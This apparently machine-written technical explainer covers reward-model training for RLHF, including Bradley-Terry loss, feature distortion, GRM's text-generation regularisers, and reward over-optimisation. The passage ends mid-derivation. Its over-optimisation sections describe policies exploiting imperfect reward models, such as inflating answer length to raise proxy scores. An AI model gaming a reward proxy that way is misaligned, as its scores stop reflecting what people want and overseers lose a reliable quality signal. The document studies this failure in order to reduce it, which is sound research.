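# Text-generation losses and other hidden-state regularisers in reward-model training

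## Reward models, hidden states and over-optimisation

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to track how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then use it to improve a language model's output, either by tuning the language model to produce higher-scoring responses or by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The first method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

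Reward models are used because most of what people want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation, can't be checked automatically. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe the reward as the missing piece when text generation is treated as reinforcement learning, because the states (the text so far) and the actions (the next token) are already defined but the reward has to come from data.

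A reward model can score text inaccurately when that text is unlike its training data. One proposed remedy is to constrain the model's hidden states during training, chiefly by training it to keep predicting text while it learns to score. Following a single comparison through the model shows why this might help.

### From text to score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. For example, the prompt might be "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" A labeller might choose the response "Cold speeds up the recrystallisation of starch, which firms the crumb" over "Fridges are dry".

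The reward model handles the two responses separately, each with the prompt in front of it. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The backbone, a pretrained language model without its output layer, then computes a vector at every token, usually with thousands of entries. This vector is the hidden state. The backbone works from left to right, so the hidden state at a token depends on that token and on everything before it, but on nothing after it. Only the last token's hidden state depends on the whole response, and that is the one the usual design reads. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the default implementation: take the hidden state $h$ at the last real token and pass it through a small linear layer with one output,

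$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $w$ and $b$ the weights of the reward head.

Pretraining does not produce a layer that scores responses, so a reward model needs a new one, called the reward head. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of reward learning to language models, the reward model began as a random linear function of the language model's final output vector. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, started from a fine-tuned model "with the final unembedding layer removed" and trained it to output a scalar. The backbone therefore holds all of the reward model's learned information about language when reward training starts.

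Say the chosen response scores 0.8 and the rejected one 0.3. The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response. The margin here is 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62, so these scores imply a 62% chance that a labeller prefers the starch answer, and the loss is minus the natural log of 0.62, about 0.47. Equal scores would have given 0.69. Had the two scores come out the other way round, the loss would have been 0.97. Training adjusts the weights to widen the margin, and it pushes less hard as the margin grows.

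The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. A score of 0.8 therefore has no meaning by itself. Before using the scores for reinforcement learning, the InstructGPT team had to shift them so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

The simplest test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that its labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so an accuracy in the low seventies may be close to the practical ceiling. In the paper's cross-validation, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of an unseen group 69.6% of the time.

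### The output layer that usually goes

The original language model also had an output layer, called the language head. It multiplies a hidden state by a large matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the results into a probability for each possible next token. A reward model doesn't use those probabilities, so developers normally discard the language head.

The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss passes through the reward head into the backbone and changes the hidden states. No term in the loss depends on whether those states can still support text prediction, so if training through a random new head damages useful pretrained representations (feature distortion), the loss does not directly penalise the damage.

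Keeping the language head makes it possible to attach a second loss. The simplest candidate is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which raises the probability of a given response. For a response of $T$ tokens, and with $\pi$ for the probabilities that the language head gives,

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y_c \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t}).$$

If a three-token response gets probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 for its successive tokens, the whole response has probability 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. The loss does not depend on the rejected response.

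The direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss uses both responses. Its inventors designed it to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and it compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

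This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a log-probability ratio in place of the score. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected one's by 3, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$ and the loss is again about 0.47.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so a model can reduce it while becoming less likely to produce the chosen one. If the chosen response's log-probability *falls* by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 6, the margin is still 0.5 and the loss is the same. Lambert describes a variant that adds a length-normalised SFT loss on the chosen response, which helps to keep its probability high, and says the same change could be made to reward-model training.

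### Regularisation

An extra term of this sort is a regulariser. Regularisation covers anything a developer adds to training in order to steer it away from solutions that fit the training data but are likely to fail elsewhere. Often it takes the form of a weighted sum,

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{reg}},$$

where the regularisation weight $\alpha$ sets the trade. At zero the developer has the ordinary method back, and at one the model doesn't learn the task at all.

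Reward models overfit easily. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfit in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which changed the batching but not the form of the loss. According to Lambert, the most common practice is still to train for one pass, and most reward models have no regularisation beyond the standard loss. He mentions Llama 2 as an exception. Its developers subtracted a margin from the score difference, so that the scores of two responses had to be further apart when the annotators' ratings showed a larger gap between them.

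Llama 2's margin acts on the scores, whereas a text-generation loss acts on the hidden states from which the scores are computed. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) attached a reward head and a language-modelling head to the same hidden states and called the resulting model GRM.

### Putting a reward model to work

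A developer needs more from a reward model than accuracy on held-out pairs, because its scores are then used to steer a language model (called the policy in reinforcement learning). The method that takes less compute is best-of-n, which samples $n$ responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing any weights. This would be the optimal way to choose among the samples if the reward model were perfect, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, but it can fail when the reward model is imperfect.

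Raising $n$ applies more pressure. The usual measure of that pressure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy $\pi$ and a starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is the average, over responses that $\pi$ generates, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. For best-of-n there is a formula:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

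The formula gives a KL of 0 for one sample, 0.64 for four and 5.9 for a thousand, so once $n$ is large, each further unit of KL requires nearly three times as many samples. The formula is an upper bound, as *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) states, though many papers treat it as exact.

Researchers can use one large pool of samples for every $n$. They sort the pool by score and calculate the probability that each response would score highest in a random draw of $n$ responses. In a pool of four with $n = 2$, these probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, from the lowest-scoring response to the highest. Averaging with these weights gives a smooth curve across values of $n$.

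The other way is reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy's weights. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. PPO clips its objective to remove the gain from moving a probability very far in one update. The loop then repeats with the updated policy, so the reward model keeps scoring new text.

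To stop the policy from wandering off, developers subtract a KL penalty from the score:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x, y) - \eta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before reinforcement learning. If a response scores 0.8 and its log-probability is −30 under the tuned policy and −36 under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then with $\eta = 0.05$ the penalty is $0.05 \times 6 = 0.3$ and the final reward is 0.5. The InstructGPT team added the penalty to reduce over-optimisation.

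PPO needs a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n to reach the same average reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers judged the two methods' outputs to be of similar quality when average reward was equal, despite PPO's larger KL. KL values therefore cannot be compared directly between the two methods.

### Over-optimisation

With enough optimisation by either method, the reward model's score keeps rising while the responses stop improving and then get worse. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

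Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive, because every point on the curve needs many new human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

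The gold score rose and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (unrelated to the regularisation weight and the DPO coefficient above). The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose this form on data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it at $n = 60{,}000$, so it was a real prediction and not just a curve drawn through points they already had.

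The gold score falls instead of levelling off, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to text outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to score length. Optimisation then produces ever longer answers, until they reach lengths that the data doesn't cover and where longer answers are no longer better. Noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, part of every gain would be illusory (half of it, with equal variances), but the gold score would still rise. The out-of-distribution explanation is Gao and colleagues' interpretation, and they did not isolate it experimentally, but much of the case for regularising reward models depends on it.

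"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but no higher gold score, so it had much the same effect as early stopping. The paper notes that this result could depend on the hyperparameters. Larger proxy reward models and more data helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

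Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the training set from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises only from about 2.5 to about 3.6 over the 500-fold increase in data. A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxies about equally well, but under either fit the best gold score rises slowly as data is added.

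Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve above to models trained with DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The true reward does not always rise at first. In a small, exactly solvable model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), optimising a proxy that overrates rare bad outputs raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, whereas optimising a proxy that overrates an already common output lowers it from the start.

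The gold model in the proxy and gold design is also a reward model, and this weakness affects everything measured with it. The gold model may share blind spots with the proxies, in which case the gold curve will look better than one based on human judgement. It also cannot measure any gap between what labellers mark and what people want. Gao and colleagues list both problems among their limitations. The design still makes it easy to compare two ways of training a proxy under the same optimisation pressure.

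If the out-of-distribution explanation is right, the reward model needs to score unfamiliar text more reliably. Its backbone was pretrained on a great deal of text before preference training began to alter it. Can keeping the language head in training preserve enough of what the backbone learned to make the scores reliable on unfamiliar prompts and responses?

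## How preference training can damage pretrained representations

Keeping the language head is worthwhile only if ordinary preference training harms the backbone. The argument that it causes harm starts from the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss.

### The pull on a hidden state

Let $h_c$ and $h_r$ be the hidden states at the last tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, and let $p = \sigma(w \cdot h_c - w \cdot h_r)$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the labeller's actual choice. (The bias $b$ cancels.) Differentiating the loss, $-\log p$, gives

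$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_c} = -(1-p)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_r} = (1-p)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -(1-p)\,(h_c - h_r).$$

A training step goes against the gradient, so it pulls the chosen response's hidden state along $w$ and the rejected response's in the opposite direction. In the bread example $p$ was 0.62, so each pull is 0.38 times the length of $w$. At any step, the direction is the same for every pair in the dataset, whether the chosen response was preferred because it was accurate, polite or short.

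At the first step, $w$ is random. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/64, so $w$ starts out almost perpendicular to the directions the backbone uses to represent accuracy or politeness. It improves as each pair adds a little of $h_c - h_r$ to it, as the third formula shows. The loss falls when $w$ turns towards a real difference between good and bad responses, but because the backbone is training at the same time, the loss also falls when the hidden states shift to suit the current $w$.

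The optimiser can change hidden states only by changing the backbone's weights. Every text passes through those weights, so the hidden states don't move exactly along $w$, and those of text absent from the preference data can move too. Working out how this affects accuracy on unfamiliar text requires a simpler model.

### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = w \cdot Bx$, where the matrix $B$ represents the backbone and $w$ is a new head. It compares fine-tuning, which updates both $B$ and $w$, with linear probing, which trains only $w$.

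Under squared error, each training input contributes a term to $B$'s gradient that acts only along that input, so training does not change how $B$ maps directions perpendicular to every training input. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of familiar inputs but not those of unfamiliar ones. Because the head is fitted to the changed features, it makes errors on the unchanged ones.

The paper illustrates this with a two-dimensional case, worked through here with example numbers. Suppose the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has found the right feature, $B = (1, 1)$, so that a head of $w = 1$ would be correct everywhere. All the training inputs lie along the first axis. Linear probing keeps $B$ fixed and finds $w = 1$. Fine-tuning from $w = 0$ raises both $w$ and the first entry of $B$, and if the steps are very small, $w^2 - B_1^2$ stays at −1 throughout. Training ends when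 $w B_1 = 1$, which happens at $w = 0.79$ and $B_1 = 1.27$. The second entry of $B$ is still 1, so the network is right on every training input but predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for the input $(0, 1)$. Stopping early would make this error larger, because $w$ rises from 0 to 0.79 over the course of training.

The damage only requires a head that starts far from the right value. The head doesn't have to be random, since in this example it starts at zero.

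Kumar and colleagues' main theorem extends this to many dimensions. If the new data extend beyond the directions in the training data, the squared error on them obeys, at every moment $t$ of fine-tuning,

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; s\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min\big(\varphi,\; \varphi^2 / \lVert w_* \rVert\big)}{(1 + \lVert w_* \rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right), \qquad \varphi^2 = \big|(w_0 \cdot w_*)^2 - (w_* \cdot w_*)^2\big|.$$

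Here $w_0$ is the starting head, $w_*$ is the ideal one, and $\varphi$ measures the mismatch between them. The number of features is $k$, and $\epsilon$ bounds the error in the pretrained features. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, is larger when the pretrained features respond more to directions outside the training data, and $s$ is the root-mean-square size of the new data along the direction in which they vary least.

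The proof relies on the link between head and features from the small example. Features in unfamiliar directions don't change, so the head has to get close to $w_*$ for the network to be accurate there. But moving the head that far also changes the features of the training inputs, and the network then makes errors on familiar inputs.

The bound is loose. With 100 features, an ideal head of length 1 and a head that starts at zero, the bracket is at most $0.025 - \epsilon$, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the pretrained features are nearly perfect. The theorem establishes that the effect exists, but its size has to be measured experimentally.

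Kumar and colleagues ran those experiments on ten distribution shifts in image data. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on new images from the training distribution and 59.3% on shifted ones, against 82.9% and 66.2% for linear probing. The gap on shifted images was widest on DomainNet, where models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings got 55.5% with fine-tuning and 79.7% with linear probing. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the best stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning got 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

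Fine-tuning did better on two of the ten shifts, both with test sets that closely replicated the original data. It also did better on a shifted set of animal photographs (71% against 66%) when the pretrained model was weaker. So freezing helps when the pretrained features are good and the new data are very different from the old. Fine-tuning can do better when either condition fails.

The remedy is to freeze the backbone, train the head until it fits, and then fine-tune the whole model. Fine-tuning then starts with the head close to its final state, so $\varphi$ is small and the features should change little. This method had the best average accuracy on both familiar images (85.7%) and shifted ones (68.9%), for about the same compute as fine-tuning alone. The proof that it works covers only perfect pretrained features, for which linear probing alone would be enough.

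They also measured how far the features moved on the animal photographs. Fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, whereas in the linear model the features of wholly unfamiliar inputs don't move at all. Training the head first cut the movement to 0.0011 and 0.0009, which is better evidence that the mismatched head causes the movement.

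Kumar and colleagues report in a footnote that, on the same animal photographs, training the head first did better than explicit regularisation. They say this needs a fuller study, and one image dataset is weak evidence. The result is still relevant to text-generation losses, because they are explicit regularisers too, and training the head first is a much simpler fix for the same problem.

### Freezing the backbone of a reward model

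Yang and colleagues cite this analysis as their reason for constraining hidden states in GRM, and they made a similar comparison on preference data. They trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and tested on held-out pairs from it and on two out-of-distribution sets. One is HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the other contains human judgements of answers to the MT-Bench questions. The scores are percentages of pairs ranked correctly. GRM is included only at the smallest data size, where the evidence for distortion is strongest.

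| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | HHH-Alignment (OOD) | MT-Bench (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
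| 400,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

With 8,000 pairs, fine-tuning the reward model beats freezing its backbone by 3.9 points in-distribution but loses by 3.7 on HHH-Alignment. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in images. On MT-Bench, fine-tuning is ahead by 0.1, although Yang and colleagues say it does worse than freezing on the out-of-distribution evaluations generally. So the direct evidence that fine-tuning a reward model can be worse than freezing its backbone is limited to one test set at one data size, without error bars.

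With more data the pattern disappears. The frozen model gains only 1.6 points in-distribution from fifty times as many pairs, and its HHH-Alignment score falls. It is underfitting, because a small head on fixed features can't represent much of what the labellers preferred. Fine-tuning is ahead on all three tests at both 40,000 and 400,000 pairs. This is consistent with the linear theory, since more pairs cover more directions and leave fewer where the features can go wrong. Damage to the backbone therefore can't fully explain the effect of fine-tuning at ordinary dataset sizes, where the model learns more than it loses.

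The frozen model also has a nonlinear head, while the fine-tuned model has a single linear layer, which may partly explain the frozen model's lead on HHH-Alignment. Overfitting would also produce a deficit at 8,000 pairs, whether or not the head is badly aligned.

Training the head first would help to separate these explanations. If a reward model with a pretrained head matched GRM at 8,000 pairs, the starting head would probably be the cause of ordinary fine-tuning's lower accuracy. If it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, GRM's advantage would need another explanation, such as the extra training signal in the text or protection against overfitting. None of GRM's accuracy tables includes this baseline. GRM's result at 8,000 pairs doesn't show which explanation is right. It beats ordinary fine-tuning by 6.8 points on HHH-Alignment but also by 2.9 points in-distribution, and feature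 distortion should mainly lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. With so few training pairs, though, even the held-out in-distribution pairs may be partly unfamiliar.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

The case for protecting hidden states also assumes that a reward model's accuracy on new text depends on them. A different comparison tests that assumption. The DPO loss uses a log-probability ratio in place of a score, so any language model can serve as a reward model without a reward head:

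$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

An implicit reward model computes its score from the language model's own probabilities, while an explicit one uses a reward head. The two can share a backbone, a dataset and the Bradley-Terry loss, and differ only in how they turn hidden states into a score. Several groups had found that implicit reward models rank unfamiliar responses less accurately. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

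Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. One existing explanation was that it has to learn both, which is harder, because raising a response's score means raising its probability. But an implicit reward model can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while the total probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 148. If the original language model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new one can rank all the responses correctly and still practically never produce a correct one.

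They checked this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. These are easy to verify and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. Each prompt described a graph with ten vertices. The chosen response was a valid cycle and the rejected one wasn't. After training on 1,000 examples, the implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%. When they sampled one answer per graph from the implicit model, none was a valid cycle, even for graphs in the training set.

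Razin and colleagues locate the cause in what one training step does to the score of some other response. They hold the hidden states fixed and update only the output layer. For an explicit reward model, a step on one preference pair changes the score of a new response, with hidden state $\bar h$, by

$$\Delta r = \eta\,(1-p)\; \bar h \cdot (h_c - h_r),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This follows directly from the gradient on $w$ above. The new response's score rises if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. Its wording matters only through the hidden state, so two responses with the same meaning and no words in common can rise together, provided that the backbone gives them similar hidden states.

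For an implicit reward model the change is a sum over every pairing of a token $a$ in the new response with a token $b$ in a training response. Each pairing contributes the similarity of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - \pi(a \mid \text{context of } b) - \pi(b \mid \text{context of } a) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid \text{context of } a)\,\pi(v \mid \text{context of } b).$$

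Pairings with the chosen response have a plus sign, and those with the rejected response have a minus sign. Suppose the chosen response has "sure" where the new one has "certainly", and in both contexts the language model gives each word a probability of 0.4, with the rest spread thinly over other words. The last term of $\rho$ is then about 0.32, so $\rho$ is $0 - 0.4 - 0.4 + 0.32 = -0.48$. If the new response had also said "sure", $\rho$ would have been 0.52. Training on "sure" therefore lowers the score of "certainly", because raising the probability of one word reduces the probability left for the other.

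In the extreme case where the hidden states are fixed and every response is a single token, an implicit reward model stays at exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens absent from the training responses, however long it trains. Each token has its own row in the language head, and the rows of unseen tokens never receive a gradient. Under the same conditions, an explicit reward model eventually ranks a new pair correctly whenever the widest-margin linear separator of the training pairs would. It generalises perfectly if the hidden states put good and bad responses on opposite sides of that separator, but otherwise this result guarantees little.

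#### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

A small controlled test supports the prediction about wording. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four handwritten forms of agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", to four forms of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly". Averaged over four language models, the explicit reward models got every pair right. The implicit ones were perfect on the original wording but only about 2% accurate on the paraphrases, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

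The differences were smaller on realistic data. The team trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and separately on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of maths solutions. As in the controlled test, they trained the backbone as well as the output layer. To change the wording for the chat models, they paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. For the maths models, they used a second set of maths problems. To change the domain, they tested the chat models on maths and code, and the maths models on chat and code.

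| Training data | Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | New domain | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | New domain | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit reward models score higher on reworded text in both settings, and by 47 points in maths. But paraphrase and translation still lower the chat-trained models' scores by 8.7 points, so those scores depend partly on how the text is worded.

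The ranking reverses when the domain changes. Implicit reward models trained on chat beat explicit ones by about 10 points on maths and code, while maths-trained models of both kinds score close to chance on chat and code. Razin and colleagues leave the cause to future work. Feature distortion is one possible cause, though their experiments don't test it. An explicit reward model needs a new output layer, whereas an implicit one keeps the pretrained layer, and distortion should do the most harm under a large shift such as the one from chat to maths.

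The gap under new wording remains when the explicit reward model trains on the hidden states at every token of the response instead of only the last. It also remains when the implicit reward model drops the reference model. These results rule out two other explanations for the gap.

An explicit reward model's ability to generalise to new wording therefore depends mostly on good hidden states. This is a reason to protect them during training, and to keep using the reward head for scoring even when the language head is retained. But the support for regularisation is indirect, because the theory assumes fixed hidden states and so can't describe how training changes them. Razin and colleagues note that letting the hidden states change adds hard-to-interpret terms to the equations, and they rely on the experiments to show that these terms don't cancel the effect.

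Razin and colleagues compare kinds of reward model but don't test any regulariser on the hidden states. The closest they come is a third kind, which prompts the language model to judge whether a response is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. It handles new wording about as well as a reward head does. The original version of this method added a text-generation loss on the chosen response, meant to preserve the model's ability to generate text, but Razin and colleagues trained without it.

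## Training a reward head and a language head together

Freezing the backbone preserves its pretrained features, but the model underfits when there are many preference pairs. Yang and colleagues designed GRM to keep the benefit of those features while fine-tuning the backbone. The backbone can change, but its hidden states must remain good enough for the original language head to predict text from them.

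### One backbone, two heads

GRM starts from a language model already tuned to follow instructions, keeps its language head, and adds a new reward head beside it. Training uses preference pairs.

1. The backbone runs once over the prompt and the chosen response, and once over the prompt and the rejected response. Each run gives a hidden state at every token.
2. The reward head turns each response's hidden state into a score, and the two scores give the Bradley-Terry loss.
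3. The language head turns the same hidden states into next-token probabilities, which give a text-generation loss.
4. The training code adds the two losses, weighted by $\alpha$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}.$$

5. The gradient of this total passes back through both heads into the backbone, and the optimiser updates the weights.

Step 3 reuses hidden states from step 1, so the second loss doesn't need another run of the backbone.

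Unlike the randomly initialised reward head, the language head is pretrained, so its gradient is informative from the start. If an update makes the response text much harder to predict, the text-generation loss rises and the next updates counteract the change.

The text-generation loss only indirectly protects the hidden state that matters most, the one the reward head reads. In the usual design, this is the state at the last token of the response. Each token's hidden state is used to predict the next token, and no token follows the last one, so the loss never acts on that state directly. It acts on the backbone weights that compute the state and on the earlier tokens' lower-layer states that feed into it. In principle, the backbone could still predict text well while distorting the final state, so whether the regulariser works has to be tested by experiment.

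The language head is not used after training. Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter GRM is on Hugging Face under the account Ray2333. The example code there gets three outputs from the model, discards the first two and keeps the reward.

### Three text-generation losses

Yang and colleagues tried three versions of $L_{\text{text}}$. Here, $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the log-probabilities that the language head gives to the whole chosen and rejected responses, and $\ell_c^{\text{ref}}$ and $\ell_r^{\text{ref}}$ are those from a frozen reference copy of the starting model.

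| Version | Loss on the language head | Extra work in training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\ell_c - \ell_c^{\text{ref}}) - \beta(\ell_r - \ell_r^{\text{ref}})\big)$ | Language head on both responses, and a reference model |
| DPO without a reference model | $-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\ell_c - \ell_r)\big)$ | Language head on both responses |
| SFT | $-\log \sigma(\beta\,\ell_c)$ | Language head on the chosen response only |

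The reference model adds the most memory. A frozen copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and Yang and colleagues used graphics cards with 49 gigabytes. They introduced the second version to avoid holding this copy in memory, though they report no memory measurements. A developer could also avoid it by computing the reference log-probabilities once before training and storing them, since a frozen model always gives the same values.

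The language head's output takes memory in all three versions. For each token in a response, the head produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. Gemma 2B, the smaller of the two backbones in the main experiments, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A response of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 256 million numbers, or half a gigabyte at two bytes each. The SFT version needs these numbers only for the chosen response.

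The three losses also behave differently during training. In the DPO version, the language model and its reference are identical at the start, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. The gradient raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected response's by equal amounts, starting at $\beta/2$ and shrinking as the margin grows. The loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, so it is an odd way to preserve the ability to generate text.

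Dropping the reference model makes the loss sensitive to length, because a longer response has more tokens and so nearly always has a lower log-probability. For example, if the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the log-probability averages −1.5 per token in both, then $\ell_c$ is −300 and $\ell_r$ is −150. With $\beta = 0.1$, the argument of the sigmoid is −15, the loss is about 15, and its slope with respect to the argument is close to its steepest. If the shorter response had been the chosen one, the argument would have been +15 and the loss less than a millionth, so the pair would hardly regularise the model. The reference model in ordinary DPO cancels this effect at the start of training.

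The SFT version has neither problem, because it always raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. It also needs the least compute. Yang and colleagues found the three versions about equally accurate with 400,000 training pairs and the SFT version most accurate with 40,000, so they made it the default. They suggest that it may do better because it is derived from an adversarial objective, in which the reward model trains against a policy that seeks high scores.

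### How much the text term weighs

For the SFT loss in the table, Yang and colleagues multiply the log-probability by $\beta$ and apply a log-sigmoid, as in the DPO loss, so that all three versions can share the same $\alpha$. The standard SFT loss is just $-\ell_c$. Yang and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$ by default.

Take the chosen response of 200 tokens again, with a log-probability of −300. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives −30. For a number this far below zero, the sigmoid is almost exactly $e^{-30}$, so minus its log is almost exactly 30. Multiplying by $\alpha$ gives 0.3. With the Bradley-Terry loss of 0.47 from the bread example, the total is

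$$L_{\text{total}} = 0.99 \times 0.47 + 0.01 \times 30 \approx 0.77.$$

The sigmoid makes almost no difference here. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\ell_c$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \ell_c}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta\,\ell_c)\big] = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\,\ell_c).$$

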